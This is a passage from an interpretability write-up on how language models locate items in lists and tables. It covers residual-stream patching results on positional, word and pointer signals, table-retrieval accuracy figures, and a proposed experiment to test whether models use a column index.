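With 20 groups of three items in Gemma 2 2B, position dominated for the first and last groups but decided only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the position in the patch, so the positional signal was still present in the middle but blurred. The word and the pointer gave sharp signals, and their relative importance depended on the item's place within its group. When the item came first, the mask stopped it from recording the words after it, and the model relied mainly on the pointer.

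The researchers then predicted the patched model's answers from different combinations of the three signals. The next table shows how similar each combination's predictions were to the model's real distribution of answers, averaged over the three places an item can have in its group. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Signals in the prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Exact position | 0.44 |
| Blurred position | 0.76 |
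| Word in the question | 0.29 |
| Pointer to the item | 0.39 |
| Word and pointer, without position | 0.67 |
| All three, with blurred position | 0.95 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.50 |

The list coordinate is influential but imprecise. Blurred position does better than either of the other signals alone or both together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasize the contrast between 0.95 and 0.44, but this understates how much position matters, because the 0.44 is for a model that always picks the exact position.

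The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of the models on all ten tasks. The blurring depends mainly on the number of groups. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list changed the results little. When the original lacked the word or item from the source, the model used the blurred position instead.

The experiment measures which signal prevails when the signals disagree. Normally they all point to the same item, so the 20% is not the share of ordinary questions that the model answers by position. The groups correspond to the rows of a table, so the experiment tests something like a row index. The question's wording and the type of item determine which member of the group to return, much as types can reveal the column in the synthetic tables.

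If row indices in tables blur in the same way, models should do worst in the middle rows. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they asked models for cells by number in tables from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32. Even GPT-4o did better in the first and last rows. The blurring also limits what small examples can show. The stories used to study the cell-based binding representation have only three entities each, and earlier studies found that position alone explained models' behaviour when there were two or three groups.

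### Tables where one coordinate fails

The tables of Ma and colleagues have no row labels, and their values are random, so types provide almost no clues. Each question gives a value in one column and asks for the value in another column of the same row. This makes it harder to attribute the row-major lead on tall tables and the column-major lead on wide ones to clues in the content.

In both formats, the Qwen coding model identified the coordinate whose cells are together in the text far more often than the one it has to reconstruct by aligning separate lines. On wide row-major tables, it identified the row more reliably and answered only 2.7% of the questions correctly. On tall column-major tables, it returned a value from the correct column in 77.0% of prompts but from the correct row in only 7.0%, and 6.7% of its answers were correct.

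Moving the headers changes which coordinate fails. In a separate set of tables of many sizes, the model answered 6.0% of prompts correctly when column-major text had all the headers at the top, and 36.4% when each header stood beside its own values. With the headers at the top, the model has to align by position twice, once to find the column and once to find the row within it.

These results are hard to reconcile with a precise column index in models of this size. An imprecise index, however, could explain why the answer came from the right column of a wide table in 4.0% of prompts. If the answers followed a bell curve centered on the right column, a standard deviation of about 10 columns would put 4% of them in that column. Most wrong answers would then come from nearby columns, whereas a model without an index would scatter them over all 64. Ma and colleagues traced each wrong answer to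 its cell but report only whether its row or column was right, so the distances from the right column have yet to be calculated.

A second experiment suggests that coordinates may not be the only difficulty. Ma and colleagues wrote lists of labelled records such as "Red=apple" and asked which value two groups share. Every value has its label next to it, so the model doesn't have to count or align anything. Yet accuracy was 17.0 points higher when each group's records were listed together than when the groups were fully interleaved. Scattered information is evidently harder to use in general, and this could explain some of the loss on wide tables.

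### A conflict test for columns

No experiment has yet put column index, header word and item into conflict as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for lists. It would take only a small change to their design. Suppose the base table contains these lines, with arbitrary codes as values:

```
name | home | age | job | pet
Bo | K7 | M2 | R5 | T9
```

The source table has the same headers in another order:

```
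name | age | job | pet | home
Bo | R5 | T9 | K7 | M2
```

The base question asks for Bo's home, which is "K7", and the source question asks for his job, which is "T9", in column 3 of the source table. A researcher copies the last token's residual stream from the source into the base. If the model looks up the answer by column index, it should answer "M2", the value in column 3 of the base table. If it uses the header word, it should answer "R5", and if it uses a pointer to the item, it should answer "T9".

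The researcher has to apply the patch before the last token's residual stream contains the answer, and can check this by using a source answer that doesn't occur in the base table. Varying the length of the cells would separate the column index from the token count. Repeating the test with 4, 20 and 64 columns would show how much the column index contributes at each width, and whether it becomes less precise in the middle columns, as position does in the middle of a list.
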